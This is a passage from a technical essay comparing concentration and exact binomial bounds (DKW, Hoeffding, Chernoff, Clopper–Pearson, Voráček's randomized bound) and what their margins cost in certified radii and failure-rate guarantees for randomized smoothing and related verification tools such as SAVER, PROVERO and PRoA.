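With 10 failures in the running example, the best $\lambda$ at the endpoint of the KL form is about 0.98. The logarithm of the centred moment generating function there, summed over all 100,000 tests, is about 9.6, but Hoeffding's lemma bounds this sum by $n\lambda^2/8$, which is about 12,100. To keep this bound small, the additive proof has to use a $\lambda$ of about 0.024, which is so small that the exponential has similar values at 10 and 30 failures.

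Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = \delta$ gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{L/(2n)}$, which is exactly the one-sided DKW margin. So a tester who fixes one threshold in advance and applies Hoeffding's inequality gets the same margin that the DKW inequality gives for all thresholds at once. DKW is weak for rare failures because of its additive form, not because it covers so many thresholds. Replacing it with a Chernoff bound therefore gains nothing if the exponent is still $2n\varepsilon^2$.

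For the model with 80 expected failures in 100,000 tests, the probability of seeing 40 or fewer failures is at most 0.97 by Hoeffding's inequality and at most 0.00005 by the multiplicative bound.

The KL form can never lose this comparison. Because $v(1-v)$ is at most 1/4, integrating twice gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p) \ge 2(p-\hat p)^2,$$

which is *Pinsker's inequality* for pass/fail tests. Every candidate $p$ that the additive bound rejects, the KL form rejects too, so at a fixed threshold its upper bound is never above the one-sided DKW bound. *Nous* (2026), a paper on certifying memory decisions, makes the same argument for lower bounds when it offers the KL form as a replacement for a Hoeffding margin.

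The multiplicative form has no such guarantee. Its exponent contains $1/(2p)$ where Hoeffding's contains 2, so its bound is weaker when $p$ exceeds 1/4. With 50,000 failures in 100,000 tests, the multiplicative margin is 0.0084 and the DKW margin is 0.0059. The multiplicative margin is larger because that form drops the factor $1-p$, but this has little effect when failures are rare.

A tester can compute both relaxations after seeing the count and report the smaller bound. Choosing between bounds after seeing the data normally increases the probability of error, and *Nous* fixes each rule beforehand in its own experiment. The choice is harmless here because the KL bound is never larger than either relaxation and is wrong with probability at most $\delta$.

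### The exact binomial bound

Chernoff bounds were especially convenient when summing binomial probabilities by hand was hard work. A computer does the sum instantly, so we can skip the approximation and solve for $p$ in the binomial tail itself:

$$U_{\mathrm{CP}}(k) = \max\Big\{p : \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} \ge \delta\Big\}.$$

This is the one-sided *Clopper–Pearson bound*, which comes from a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. The Chernoff bound is at least as large as the tail probability, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is never above the KL form. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* accordingly calls the KL form the "Chernoff relaxation of a Clopper–Pearson interval".

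With no failures, the two bounds coincide. The only term in the sum is $(1-p)^n$, and setting it equal to $\delta$ gives $p = 1-\delta^{1/n}$ again. Since $(1-p)^n \le e^{-np}$, this bound is at most $L/n$.

For $n = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the upper bounds on $p$ are as follows. The last two columns show the bounds as failures become common.

| Bound | $k = 0$ | $k = 10$ | $k = 1{,}000$ | $k = 50{,}000$ |
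|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate $k/n$ | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| One-sided DKW, same as Hoeffding | 0.00588 | 0.00598 | 0.01588 | 0.5059 |
| Multiplicative Chernoff | 0.000138 | 0.000305 | 0.01125 | 0.5084 |
| KL form of Chernoff | 0.000069 | 0.000267 | 0.01122 | 0.5059 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.000069 | 0.000241 | 0.01101 | 0.5049 |

The DKW bound is 85 times the Clopper–Pearson bound with no failures, 25 times with 10, and only 1.4 times with 1,000. With 50,000 failures, the two bounds are nearly equal.

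The choice among the three bounds below DKW in the table matters much less. With 10 failures, the KL form is 11% above Clopper–Pearson and the multiplicative form is 27% above. Most of the improvement comes from letting the margin depend on the failure rate, and exact computation adds a bit more. Langford makes the same distinction, writing that exact calculation can bring "functional (rather than merely constant)" improvements over the additive bound.

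At $k = 50{,}000$, the KL form and DKW agree to four decimal places, but Clopper–Pearson still has a 17% smaller margin. This gap comes from using Markov's inequality instead of the true tail.

The exact Clopper–Pearson method also improves the lower bound, which becomes positive after one failure instead of 588. The bound is only about $10^{-8}$ after one failure and about 0.00003 after 10.

The KL form is still the right choice in one case, when a tester records graded severities between 0 and 1. Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply to these because it needs a count of passes and failures. The tester could convert the severities to passes and failures first, but that loses information.

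Another common shortcut is to treat the observed rate as normally distributed and add a few estimated standard deviations. Langford tried this with decision trees on a collection of standard datasets and got intervals that extended below 0 or above 1. If the classifier makes no errors on the test set, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, even though a finite test can't prove that the model never fails.

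The problem persists after the first few failures. With 10 failures in the running example, the normal approximation gives an upper bound of 0.000198. A model with exactly that failure probability would produce 10 or fewer failures about 1.2% of the time, which is 12 times the allowed error probability.

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, use the normal approximation because the exact bound has no closed form and they want to study how the bound changes with $n$. This is reasonable for their purpose, but their analysis assumes that the vote share stays a fixed distance away from 1, so it doesn't cover the limit of very rare failures.

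### Voráček's randomized bound

The Clopper–Pearson bound, often called exact, uses the exact binomial tail, but the probability that the bound is false is usually below $\delta$. Voráček explains that a count has only $n+1$ possible values, so there are only $n+1$ possible bounds, and this probability can equal $\delta$ for at most $n+1$ values of $p$. Langford therefore overstates slightly in calling the bound "essentially, perfectly tight".

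In the running example, the Clopper–Pearson upper bounds for 9 and 10 failures are 0.000227 and 0.000241. If the true $p$ lies between them, the bound is false only when the model fails 9 times or fewer. The probability of this is 0.1% at the lower end of the range but only 0.04% at the upper end. If $p$ is below 0.000069, the bound is never false, because even zero failures give a bound of 0.000069. The allowed risk of a false bound then goes unused, as it does under the DKW inequality over a range 85 times as wide.

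An example from Voráček illustrates the fix (he counts successes, but we count failures here). Take two tests and $\delta = 0.05$. The Clopper–Pearson upper bounds are 0.776 after no failures, 0.975 after one and 1 after two. If the true $p$ is 0.5, all three bounds hold, so the allowed 5% chance of error goes unused. We can't always lower the bound for zero failures below 0.5, because a model with $p = 0.5$ passes both tests 25% of the time, but we can lower it some of the time.

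To do this, Voráček draws an extra random number $W$, uniform between 0 and 1, and uses

$$U_{\mathrm{r}}(k, W) = \sup\Big\{p : \Pr[K < k] + W\,\Pr[K = k] > \delta\Big\},$$

where $K$ is a binomial count with failure probability $p$. With $W = 1$ this is the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound for $k$ failures. As $W$ approaches 0, it approaches the bound for $k-1$ failures. In the two-test example, the bound excludes 0.5 only if there are no failures and $W$ is at most 0.2, which happens with probability $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$. The budget is now fully used, and the same calculation works for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

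Voráček also proves that no valid bound can do better. Any upper confidence bound defines a test for each candidate value $q$, which rejects $q$ when the bound falls below it. If the bound is valid, the test rejects $q$ with probability at most $\delta$ when $q$ is the true value. Within this limit, we want the test to reject $q$ as often as possible when the true value is some smaller $p$.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test rejects $q$ for the outcomes most probable under $p$ relative to $q$. For binomial counts with $p < q$, these are the lowest counts, whatever the value of $p$. So the best test rejects $q$ for all counts below a cutoff and, at the cutoff, rejects just often enough that a true $q$ is rejected with total probability $\delta$. The randomized bound applies this test to every $q$ simultaneously, so no other valid bound excludes a too-large value more often.

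The gain in the running example is modest. With 10 failures, the randomized bound is between 0.000227 and 0.000241. With no failures, it is approximately $(L + \ln W)/n$, which averages 0.000059, 14% below the ordinary bound.

The optimal bound drops to zero when there are no failures and $W$ is below 0.001, because no candidate then satisfies the condition. The tester would have to report, "with 99.9% confidence", that the model never fails. The procedure is still valid, because this happens rarely enough to stay within the allowed error probability, but nobody should believe that particular certificate.

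Two testers with identical data can also report different bounds, and a tester who redraws $W$ until the bound looks good loses the 99.9% guarantee. Anyone who uses the randomized version should therefore fix the random seed before running the test.

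## What the margin costs in a certified radius

With no failures in 100,000 samples, the DKW bound on the failure probability is 85 times the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the samples are noisy copies of one image, each bound can be converted into a certified radius, and the Clopper–Pearson radius is only about 1.5 times the DKW radius. This gap is much smaller, but it still determines which radii a tester can certify.

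### From votes to a radius

To make a noisy copy of an image, Cohen and colleagues add an independent normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. They guess the top class from a small first batch of copies, then count the $k$ failures in a fresh batch of $n$ copies and compute an upper confidence bound $U$ on the failure probability $p$. If $U \ge 1/2$, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns the guessed class and the radius

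$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-U),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse.

The fresh batch keeps the chance of a false certificate within the error budget. If the tester used one batch both to pick the class and to count its votes, it would always count votes for whichever class happened to do best in that batch. With two classes tied at one half, this would double the chance of a false certificate.

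The radius is a Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25 each or a thousand pixels by 8 each, on the usual pixel range of 0 to 255.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose an attacker shifts the image by a distance $r$. We know the failure probability $p$ at the original image, but not which noisy copies fail. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, in the worst case the failures are the copies whose probability the shift increases the most. For normal noise, those are the copies furthest along the direction of the shift, so the worst base classifier fails exactly on the far side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift.

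Along any one direction the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, so a boundary that cuts off probability $p$ lies at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$ from the image. After the shift, the failure probability is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r}{\sigma} - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\right).$$

The worst-case failure probability reaches one half when the shifted image lies on the worst-case boundary, at distance $r = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$ from the original image. The certified radius is this distance computed with $U$ in place of the unknown $p$.

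A base classifier with such a boundary exists, so nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote share alone. A tester who wants a larger radius needs a better bound on $p$, more noise, or extra knowledge about the network.

### Slack near a vote share of 1

The slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ is one over the normal density at the boundary. It is about 2.5 at a vote share of 0.5 and about 2,500 at 0.9999. The density is so low far out in the tail that a tiny change in $p$ moves the boundary a long way. Adding 0.001 to a failure probability of 0.5 moves the boundary by 0.0025σ, while adding it to a failure probability of 0.0001 moves the boundary from 3.72σ to 3.06σ.

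Relative errors reduce the radius much less. Doubling a failure probability of 0.0001 only reduces the radius from 3.72σ to 3.54σ. The additive DKW margin therefore affects the radius much more than the choice between Chernoff bounds, which differ by a relative error.

For the running example, with $n = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the radii are:

| Failures $k$ | Radius if $p$ were exactly $k/n$ | DKW | Clopper–Pearson |
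|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 2.52σ | 3.81σ |
| 10 | 3.72σ | 2.51σ | 3.49σ |
| 1,000 | 2.33σ | 2.15σ | 2.29σ |
| 10,000 | 1.28σ | 1.25σ | 1.26σ |

When one copy in ten fails, the choice of bound hardly affects the radius. When failures are rare, the DKW radius barely depends on how many there are. It is nearly the same for 0 and 10 failures, while the Clopper–Pearson radius differs by 0.32σ. For 10 failures, the KL form of the Chernoff bound gives a radius of 3.46σ, only 0.03σ smaller than the one from the exact binomial tail.

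The first row is a ceiling, because no vote can be better than unanimous. Cohen and colleagues see it in their plots, where the fraction of images certified at a given radius declines gradually and then drops to zero. With $\sigma = 1$, their ImageNet classifier was correct and certified at radius 3.0 for 12% of test images. The DKW ceiling at that noise level is 2.52, so with a DKW margin the figure would be 0%. (Their summary table also pairs a radius of 2.0 with $\sigma = 0.5$. The default sample size can't support this, because the ceiling there is 1.91, and the noise level is probably a misprint for 1.0.)

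The DKW margin has less effect at smaller radii. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the same paper certifies 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, which is 2σ. An image qualifies with up to about 2,130 failures under Clopper–Pearson and up to 1,687 under DKW, so only images with failure counts between those limits would lose their certificate.

### Why a factor of 85 becomes a factor of 1.5

Suppose the vote is unanimous, and let $q = \ln(1/\delta)/n$. The Clopper–Pearson bound on the failure probability is then about $q$. The DKW bound is $\sqrt{q/2}$, which is larger by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{2q}$, and this factor grows like $\sqrt n$. The radius changes much less, because normal noise exceeds a distance $d$ with probability roughly $e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, so the squared radius is roughly proportional to the logarithm of one over the failure bound. Replacing $q$ with $\sqrt{q/2}$ roughly halves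 this logarithm, which divides the radius by about $\sqrt 2$.

The factor of 2 under the root and the other terms we dropped become negligible only slowly as $n$ grows. The Clopper–Pearson radius is 1.57 times the DKW radius at $n = 1{,}000$ (2.46σ against 1.57σ), 1.51 times at 100,000, and 1.49 times at 10 million, and the ratio's limit is 1.41.

A bounded ratio of radii sounds harmless, but it looks different if we fix the radius and ask for the number of samples. For a unanimous vote at $\delta = 0.001$:

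| Radius to certify | Samples with Clopper–Pearson | Samples with DKW |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 | 138 |
| 2σ | 301 | 6,674 |
| 3σ | 5,114 | 1.9 million |
| 4σ | 218,000 | 3.4 billion |

(Cohen and colleagues put the requirement for 4σ at about $10^5$, which is a rough reading of their own formula.)

To match a Clopper–Pearson certificate from $n$ unanimous votes, the DKW inequality needs about $n^2/(2\ln(1/\delta))$ unanimous votes. For the running example's radius of 3.81σ, this is about 720 million noisy copies. Certifying one photograph would take nine days at the ImageNet speed used earlier. Clopper–Pearson needs only about 1,170 copies to certify the 2.52σ radius that DKW gives with 100,000.

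Tightening the error budget reduces the certified radius less than the margin does. A tester who wants all 10,000 CIFAR-10 certificates to hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence can use $\delta = 10^{-7}$ for each image, and the Clopper–Pearson ceiling only falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

Certificates based on vote counts already use the Clopper–Pearson bound, so for them the DKW figures above, including the 1.3σ loss, are hypothetical. The unanimous-vote formula in Cohen and colleagues is the Clopper–Pearson one, and Voráček describes the interval as a standard component of smoothing pipelines. The comparison matters for methods that use a DKW or Hoeffding margin, and for anyone considering replacing Clopper–Pearson with one because its formula is simple.

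### Uniform noise and a linear radius

The loss depends on the shape of the noise. To certify against changes with a small $\ell_1$ length (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), a tester can add uniform noise between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ to each pixel. Voráček lists this as one of the usual choices for $\ell_1$ changes, though later work found better noise.

The noisy copies of an image then fill a cube with sides of length $2\lambda$. If an attacker changes the image by a total of $r$, the shifted cube overlaps the original one except for a share of at most $r/(2\lambda)$. Inside the overlap the two distributions have the same density, so the failures there have probability at most $p$. Even if every copy outside the overlap fails, the failure probability after the shift is at most $p + r/(2\lambda)$. This stays below one half as long as

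$$r < \lambda(1-2p).$$

This radius is linear in $p$, with no steep region near zero, so the 85-fold gap in the failure probability that reduces the radius by a third under Gaussian noise has little effect here. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the DKW bound gives a radius of 0.988λ and the Clopper–Pearson bound gives 0.9999λ, a loss of just over 1%. With 1,000 votes, the radii are 0.88λ and 0.99λ.

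### Certifying outputs that are not classes

Some smoothing methods need more than a vote count and use the DKW inequality, for example to certify a network's average confidence score. The tail matters a lot in one of these methods, *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021), which extends smoothing to networks that output an image, a bounding box or another structured object, for which a majority vote makes no sense.

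The method starts with a distance between outputs. For the bounding boxes of a face detector, this is the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the ratio of the area two boxes share to the area they cover together. The smoothed output is the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the outputs on noisy copies of the input. The certificate has two parts, an input radius $r$ and an output distance. If the input changes by at most $r$, the smoothed output moves by at most that distance.

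To find that distance, take a larger ball around the centre and count every output outside it as a failure. We need the failure probability to stay below one half, with a small allowance, for every input within $r$. By the flat-boundary argument, it is enough that the ball contains a share

$$v = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.55) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the outputs for the original input, where 0.55 is one half plus the allowance of 0.05 that Kumar and Goldstein use. For $r = 2\sigma$ the ball must contain 98.3% of the outputs. So we need an upper confidence bound on the 98.3% quantile of the distances from the centre. The certified movement is three times this bound, because of the triangle inequality and because the procedure only finds the best centre approximately.

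The method draws $m$ fresh outputs, sorts their distances from the centre, and reads off the empirical quantile at the level

$$v + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

instead of $v$. By the DKW inequality, the ball with this radius contains at least a share $v$ of all outputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$. But if the level exceeds 1, there is no such quantile and the procedure fails. With $\delta = 0.005$ and 10,000 distances, the margin is 0.0163, and this happens for any $r$ above 2.01σ. A million distances only raise the limit to 2.82σ. The face-detection experiment used 10,000 distances and values of $r$ up to 2σ, so it only just fits.

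A binomial bound would remove most of this restriction, because the level $v$ depends only on settings that the tester fixes before sampling. Let $\xi$ be the true $v$-quantile of the distances, and suppose we report the $(s+1)$-th largest sampled distance. The report is too small only if at most $s$ of the sampled distances reach $\xi$. Each one does so with probability at least $1-v$, so we can choose the largest $s$ with

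$$\sum_{j=0}^{s}\binom{m}{j}(1-v)^j v^{m-j} \le \delta.$$

This is the binomial tail used in the Clopper–Pearson bound, with distances at or beyond $\xi$ counted as failures. It gives an order-statistic bound on a quantile, where *order statistics* are the sorted sample values. The bound holds for any distribution of the distances, even when some of them are tied.

With 10,000 distances and $r = 2\sigma$, about 168 distances should lie beyond the true quantile. The DKW rule reports the fifth largest distance, and the binomial rule reports roughly the 135th largest. Kumar and Goldstein count the overlap as zero when the detector finds no face. If that happens in five of the 10,000 noisy copies, the fifth largest distance is 1, the maximum, and the DKW certificate guarantees nothing. The binomial rule tolerates more than a hundred such misses. It also raises the limit on $r$ from 2.01σ to 3.15σ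 with 10,000 distances, and from 2.82σ to 4.28σ with a million.

The detector in their experiment evidently had small errors even in the tail. At $r = 2\sigma$ the certified Jaccard distance stayed below 0.2, so even an attacked image gets a box that overlaps the original by at least 80%. The DKW margin didn't spoil that result, but it would have weakened the certificate for a less reliable detector.

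Nor does the method use what DKW offers in exchange. In the experiments $\sigma$ grows in proportion to $r$, so each certificate has its own noise and its own sample, and needs only one quantile. The simultaneous guarantee would help a tester who wanted certificates for many values of $r$ from a single sample. (The method also uses Hoeffding's inequality to check that the first ball contains about half of the outputs, but near one half an additive margin costs very little.)

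### A DKW tolerance that never reaches the radius

Hong, Wang and Hong (2022), in *UniCR*, use the DKW inequality for a different step. Their framework computes certified radii numerically for any continuous noise distribution, even when nobody has derived a formula for the radius. It bounds the vote share in the usual way, then finds the worst-case set of failures. That set depends on the ratio of the shifted noise density to the original one, and the framework estimates the distribution of this ratio from samples.

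The paper's confidence calculation applies the two-sided DKW inequality with a tolerance of 0.1 to four estimated probabilities. With 400 samples, all four are within 0.1 of the truth with probability at least 99.7%. But the algorithm inserts the vote share directly into the inverse of the estimated distribution without ever subtracting the 0.1. Subtracting it from the vote share would leave at most 0.9, which would cap the radius at 1.28σ for Gaussian noise.

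So the confidence statement doesn't cover the radius the method reports. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not always hold strictly, though they attribute this to the approximate optimization. Their radii agree closely with the known formulas, and none of the attacks they tried succeeded within a certified radius. These results are evidence that the errors are small, but they don't guarantee it. The problem looks fixable because the density ratio depends only on the noise, so a tester could draw more samples of it without running the network and use a much smaller tolerance.

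### Sample size and interval choice in experiments

For vote-based certificates, using fewer samples lowers the average certified radius. Seferis and colleagues measured this effect on the original smoothing classifiers, using Clopper–Pearson bounds at $\delta = 0.001$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the average radius was 0.501 with 10,000 samples, 0.430 with 1,000 and 0.276 with 100. On ImageNet it was 0.734, 0.602 and 0.326. Across all noise levels, going from 10,000 samples to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 13–19% on CIFAR-10 and 18–30% on ImageNet. Going from 10,000 to 100 reduced it by about half.

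They also derive a rule of thumb for the average radius with $n$ samples, relative to unlimited sampling:

$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt n},$$

where $z$ is the normal quantile for the error budget, 3.09 here. It assumes that the vote shares are mostly above 0.8 but not extremely close to 1. The rule predicts a loss of 48% from 10,000 samples to 100, close to the measured 45–49% on CIFAR-10 and a little below the 51–56% on ImageNet.

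The averages above are only 1σ to 1.5σ, where the ceiling rarely matters, so I would be careful about concluding that 1,000 samples are enough.

 

A certificate at 3σ needs at least 5,114 samples, however good the classifier is. With fewer samples, the certified-accuracy curves in the same paper shift by a roughly constant amount, until each one reaches its maximum radius and drops to zero.

A fixed sample size is also wasteful if the tester only wants to know whether an image is robust at one given radius, since a few dozen votes are enough to decide for many images. But an ordinary bound is only valid if the sample size doesn't depend on the votes. Voráček solves this with *confidence sequences*, which are bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once. One version computes a Clopper–Pearson bound only when the sample size reaches a power of two, and gives the $j$-th doubling a share $1/(j(j+1))$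 of the allowed failure probability. These shares add up to 1. Another version uses a betting game like the one in Reeve's proof of the DKW inequality, except that it proceeds from vote to vote instead of from threshold to threshold.

On CIFAR-10, the betting version needed 531 samples on average to decide whether an image was robust at radius 0.5, and 2,130 at radius 2. An earlier adaptive method, which tries four fixed sample sizes in turn and splits the budget equally among them, needed 1,976 and 4,623 at the same radii.

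Improving on the Clopper–Pearson interval increases the radius much less. Voráček's randomized bound raises the median radius for 100,000 unanimous votes from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, tries a different improvement. The radius formula has a more general form,

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

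where $p_A$ is the vote share of the top class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The standard way to use it is to compute a separate Clopper–Pearson bound for each share and split the error budget between them. Liang bounds the difference jointly instead. On CIFAR-10, the joint bound raised the share of certified images by about 1% or less at radii up to 2.0 (from 66.2% to 67.0% at 2.0, for example), and from 58.2% to 61.4% at 2.5.

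Those gains are plausible, but the results at larger radii aren't. The standard method certifies no images at 3.0 or above, while the joint bound supposedly certifies 53.8% at 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5. Even after a unanimous vote over $n$ samples, any valid bound without extra randomness must allow for a failure probability of $1-\delta^{1/n}$, with all the failures going to one runner-up class. No such method can therefore certify a radius above $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\delta^{1/n})$. The standard method's ceiling follows the same formula, with a fraction of $\delta$ in place of $\delta$. With 100 samples and $\delta = 0.001$, the limit is 1.50σ, and the standard method already reaches 1.45σ if it halves $\delta$, or 1.35σ if it divides $\delta$ among all ten classes. Joint estimation can raise the ceiling by a few percent, or perhaps a tenth, but not from below 3.0 to 4.5.

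## What the margin costs in a failure-rate guarantee

A certified radius depends roughly on the square root of the logarithm of the failure probability, so most of the difference between the DKW and Clopper–Pearson bounds doesn't show up in the radius. A claim that at most a fraction $p_0$ of inputs fail uses the failure probability directly, so the tester has to make up the whole difference with more samples.

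### Samples needed when nothing fails

If the model passes all $n$ tests, the DKW bound equals its margin, and the exact bound is $1-\delta^{1/n}$. Setting each of them equal to $p_0$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n_{\mathrm{DKW}} = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2p_0^2}, \qquad n_{\mathrm{exact}} = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p_0}.$$

The ratio is about $1/(2p_0)$, whatever the error budget. For $\delta = 0.001$:

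| Claimed limit $p_0$ | Samples with DKW | Samples with the exact bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34,539 | 688 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 3,453,878 | 6,905 | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 345,387,764 | 69,075 | 5,000 |

These are minimum sample sizes, and a test of minimum size is hard to pass. A model that fails on one in 10,000 inputs has a failure rate one-tenth of the 0.001 limit, but it gets through 6,905 tests without a failure only half the time. With DKW's 3.45 million tests, a model would need a failure probability of about one in five million to have the same chance. Under the exact bound, a model could fail about 3,270 of those 3.45 million tests and still pass.

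A sensible tester therefore plans for some failures. With a limit of 0.001, the exact bound needs about 9,200 samples to tolerate one failure and about 24,000 to tolerate ten. If the model fails at half the permitted rate, about 34,000 samples are typically enough, with around 17 failures. DKW needs about 13.8 million, still about 400 times as many.

### SAVER's two sample-size rules

The 2024 SAVER toolbox lets the user choose between a DKW rule and a rule from *scenario optimization*, a method that replaces a probabilistic constraint with a finite sample of cases. The scenario method finds the smallest enlargement of the set of acceptable outputs that contains every sampled output. The size of that enlargement is the largest sampled score, because SAVER scores each output by its signed distance from the set. If the largest score is zero or negative, the original set already passes.

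Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues take the sample size from a general formula,

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p_0}\cdot\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + d\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of quantities being optimized, here 1. Like the exact bound, this grows with $1/p_0$ rather than $1/p_0^2$. For a single enlargement we can do better by a direct argument. The enlarged set misses more than a fraction $p_0$ of outputs only if all $N$ samples avoid the worst fraction $p_0$, which has probability at most $(1-p_0)^N$. This is the zero-failure calculation again. The toolbox's three examples all use $\delta = 0.001$ and a DKW tolerance equal to $p_0$:

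| Example | Limit $p_0$ | DKW rule (two-sided) | Scenario rule | Exact zero-failure count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with heavy-tailed inputs | 0.001 | 3,800,452 | 12,510 | 6,905 |
| Digit classifier with noisy images | 0.01 | 38,005 | 1,251 | 688 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 0.1 | 381 | 126 | 66 |

The 381 taxiing simulations took two hours. At that speed, certifying a failure-rate limit of 0.001 instead of 0.1 would take a day and a half with the exact bound and about two years with one-sided DKW, even if the aircraft never failed.

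The larger sample does seem to help in the first example. The inputs follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and the acceptable outputs are those within 20,000 of the origin. The DKW method shrinks this radius to 767, while the scenario method shrinks it only to 16,221.

But the two radii don't have the same guarantee. The toolbox computes the radius containing 99.9% of the sampled outputs without adding the DKW margin of 0.001, so the inequality guarantees only 99.8% at a radius of 767. With the margin added, the ball would have to contain all 3.8 million sampled outputs. The tail of a Cauchy distribution falls in proportion to one over the distance, so the furthest output is typically thousands of times further away than the 99.9% quantile, and the radius would be in the millions. An order-statistic bound on the same sample would leave about 3,610 outputs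 outside the ball instead of 3,800. By the same tail law, it would give the full 99.9% guarantee at a radius of about 810.

The runway corridor has the same problem. SAVER used DKW to find a widening of 0.9 metres, but this is certified for only 80% of runs, because the tolerance of 0.1 is added to the permitted 10% of failures. The scenario method used a third as many simulations and found a widening of 1.25 metres, which meets the 90% requirement.

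### PROVERO's tests against a threshold

Often a tester only needs to know whether $p$ is below a limit. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool for this. The user sets a threshold $\theta$ and a tolerance $\eta$. The tool should answer "yes" if $p \le \theta$ and "no" if $p > \theta + \eta$, each with probability at least $1-\delta$, so a "yes" certifies that $p$ is at most $\theta + \eta$.

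Its building block distinguishes $p \le \theta_1$ from $p > \theta_2$ with

$$N = \frac{\big(\sqrt{3\theta_1}+\sqrt{2\theta_2}\big)^2}{(\theta_2-\theta_1)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples, by multiplicative Chernoff bounds on both sides of a cutoff. If the thresholds are small, so is the numerator. With $\theta_1 = 0$ the formula reduces to $2\ln(1/\delta)/\theta_2$, which is twice the exact zero-failure count.

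The tool starts with widely separated pairs of thresholds, which need few samples, and halves the gap until a test gives an answer or the gap reaches $\eta$. For a network with $p = 0.3$ and a threshold of 0.1, it needed 4,246 samples to return "no" with 99% confidence.

Baluta and colleagues compared this with direct estimation using $12\ln(1/\delta)/\eta^2$ samples, or 55 million for $\eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$. On small image classifiers with $\theta = 0.0001$ and the same $\eta$, PROVERO needed 80,424 samples on average, 687 times fewer. The savings in other settings were 27-fold and 74-fold. These savings are partly due to a weak baseline. Its sample size comes from a multiplicative Chernoff bound with $p$ replaced by 1, which discards the bound's main advantage, and is six times what one-sided Hoeffding would need for the same tolerance. Against Hoeffding, the 687-fold saving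 would be about 115-fold.

In the 687-fold setting, running every test in the halving sequence takes about 83,100 samples, and the reported median was 83,121. So for a typical image none of the early tests was conclusive, and the saving came from Chernoff bounds at small thresholds rather than from halving. A single binomial test that draws about 10,550 samples and returns "yes" if at most four fail would satisfy both accuracy conditions.

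The paper also makes a small error in this setting. Its form of the Chernoff bound for counts above their expected value is valid only if the excess is at most the expected value, and here the excess is almost three times that. But this bound only controls how often the tool rejects a good network, so a "yes" is still valid.

A "yes" means that random perturbations up to a given size rarely fool the network, though an attack might still find one that does. Baluta and colleagues found that the largest size with a "yes" at $\theta = 0.001$ correlated strongly with the smallest size at which a standard gradient-based attack succeeded (0.86 on average, with 25 images per network). This correlation makes the largest "yes" size useful for comparing networks.

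### PRoA and the price of stopping early

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, tested classifiers on randomly rotated, blurred, recoloured and otherwise transformed copies of an image. Their method keeps sampling until it can decide whether the failure probability is below 5%. Since the sample size now depends on the results, they replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a version that holds at every sample size simultaneously. Its margin after $n$ samples is

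$$\varepsilon(n) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \ln(24/\delta)/1.8}{n}}.$$

The method certifies the image once $k/n + \varepsilon(n)$ falls to 5%, and rejects it once $k/n - \varepsilon(n)$ exceeds 5%.

This margin is still additive. At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the budget in their ImageNet experiments, certifying an image takes at least 6,913 samples even if no copy fails. An ordinary two-sided Hoeffding bound with a fixed sample size takes 4,744, and the exact bound takes 449. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires about 46% more samples than fixing the sample size, while the additive form requires about ten times as many as the exact bound. Voráček's confidence sequences for randomized smoothing allow early stopping without the additive margin.

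Early stopping helps most with bad images. If every copy of an image fails, about 20 samples are enough to reject it. Zhang and colleagues report averages between 2,420 and 9,950 samples per image, depending on the network and the transformation. The lowest averages came from blurring, where few images passed.

In one CIFAR-10 comparison they stopped after 10,000 samples. The margin at that point is 0.0416, so certification requires at most 83 failures. With a fixed sample of 10,000, the exact bound would certify an image with up to about 367. (In that comparison, 14 of the 500 images reached the limit without a decision.)

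The method also overcounts failures. It counts a copy as a failure if the network's output for any class moves by at least half the gap between the top two classes. A smaller movement can't change the predicted class, but one this large doesn't always change it.

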